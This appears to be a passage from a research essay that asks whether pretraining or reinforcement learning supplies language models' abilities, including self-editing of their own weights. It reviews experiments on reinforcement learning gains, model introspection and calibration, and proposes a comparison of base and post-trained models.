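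The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 tries by merging several rewrites into one valid step, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The pretraining data contained no merged steps, so this procedure was new, though the model built it from rewrites it already knew.

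Pretraining still determined whether the model could build merged steps. They appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained many reductions in a row. A similar number of reductions scattered among other moves did not work. Abdulsalam and colleagues then found merged steps in Qwen3-4B when they trained it to simplify logic circuits, so the effect isn't confined to tiny models.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asked what a model needs before reinforcement learning can help. The tasks combined two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. Qu used supervised examples to control what each model knew, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

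| Training before reinforcement learning | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The second model could do each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so training had no successes to reward. A Gemma model with the same preparation did improve, from 0% to 47.6%. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

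The third row also shows why nobody can divide the credit into percentages. The combined examples alone brought the success rate to 6.4%, reinforcement learning without them achieved nothing, and together they reached 45.2%, so most of the gain required both. Self-editing is probably similar. A model needs some knowledge of networks to earn rewards for editing them well, but even with a lot of knowledge it may give up or submit a bad edit.

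*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included some difficult problems but not many. When pretraining had included more of them, the model was already good and had less to gain.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the results of Yue and colleagues. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion weights. Applying reinforcement learning directly to it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Perhaps the fine-tuning, rather than the reinforcement learning, had narrowed what the model would try.

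That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the crossover. The crossover often appeared only after tens or hundreds of tries, but Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 tries.

Self-editing also involves using tools, which most of these experiments leave out. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that require two searches, where the second depends on what the first one finds. Given 64 tries per question, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one, a difference that would occur fairly often by chance. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation. A copy trained on expert demonstrations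 for the same practice questions solved 73. The reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that this copy did not, and the copy solved one that the reinforcement learning version did not. Here too, the starting model had already been through post-training.

### Do models know their own states?

A model that could observe its own workings might choose better edits to itself. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn from their behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first one's responses from the same data. Llama 3 70B predicted its own responses correctly about 48% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses correctly about 32% of the time. The advantage held only for simple tasks.

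Researchers have since disputed what such an advantage means. According to a review by Zhang and colleagues, Siyuan Song and colleagues compared 21 models' statements about language with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. They found that matches between the two reflected general similarity between models rather than a model's special access to its own workings. In another test, models were no better at working out their own temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of their output) than another model's.

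In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, added it while the model was processing an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an inserted thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A model that always answered "yes" would never miss an insertion, so Lindsey also ran trials with nothing inserted. Anthropic's released models almost never reported an inserted thought in those trials. A base model often did, and its correct detections did not outnumber its false alarms.

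Post-training therefore seems to matter for this kind of self-report, but it can make another kind less accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Post-training increased the average gap between probability and accuracy from under 1 percentage point to about 7. Next-word training directly rewards accurate probabilities, so it is a plausible source of the model's limited ability to estimate whether its answers are right.

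A model that can detect a change may also still be unable to resist it. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which inserted activity altered the behaviour of models even though they had been trained to notice it. Other models could describe tendencies they had acquired in fine-tuning, such as a preference for risk, without being trained to describe them.

In a July 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning incomplete and unreliable fragments of self-knowledge. They also describe self-modification as shallow and limited to code, but this is out of date, since Fan and colleagues' model changed its own weights that November. The conclusion about introspection still looks right, because that model relied on measurements that another model with the same access could also have made. Its success suggests that a model can edit itself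 usefully without much introspection.

### What can model size prove?

Only the largest of Fan and colleagues' four models improved itself. Pretraining may explain this, since larger models usually learn more from it, but so may post-training, which can also work better on a larger model.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning can depend more on its pretraining data than on its size. When Bansal and colleagues quadrupled the size of their model and kept the data the same, its scores on competition mathematics rose, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model had. The small model gained substantially more from reinforcement learning when they added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining.

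Sudden success at one model size may also come from gradual improvement. If a session needs six steps and a model completes each one 60% of the time, it will succeed in about 5% of sessions. At 90% per step, it will succeed in 53%. Most of Fan and colleagues' comparison used one session per model, so such a difference could easily look like an ability that only the larger model has.

### The missing experiment

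No published study seems to have given the base and post-trained versions of one model the same self-editing task and the same tools. Olmo 3 would be a reasonable candidate for this comparison because its developers released both versions, and its largest model has 32 billion weights, slightly more than the model that succeeded in Fan and colleagues' study.

Base models often fail to follow instructions, so the base and post-trained versions would both need the same worked examples of a session in their prompts. Otherwise the base model might fail only because it didn't write its commands in the right format. Researchers should also let each version edit the other's weights. If the post-trained model improved both sets of weights and the base model improved neither, its success would come from skill at editing, not from having weights that are easier to improve.

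Each version would need more than one session. Fan and colleagues report that the sessions behind their largest gains took a few hours on a single processor, so many laboratories could run 64 sessions per version. About three of every 64 useless edits would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level, so each apparent success would need a second check on new problems.

If the base model succeeded in even a few sessions, pretraining would already have supplied the whole skill in a weak form, and post-training would mainly have made it reliable. If it never succeeded and the post-trained version often did, post-training would have added something the base model lacked in practice. Neither result would show how much pretraining the skill requires. To find that out, researchers would have to use the method Mao and colleagues used for arithmetic, giving the same post-training to versions of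 the model from different points in pretraining and seeing when self-editing starts to work.
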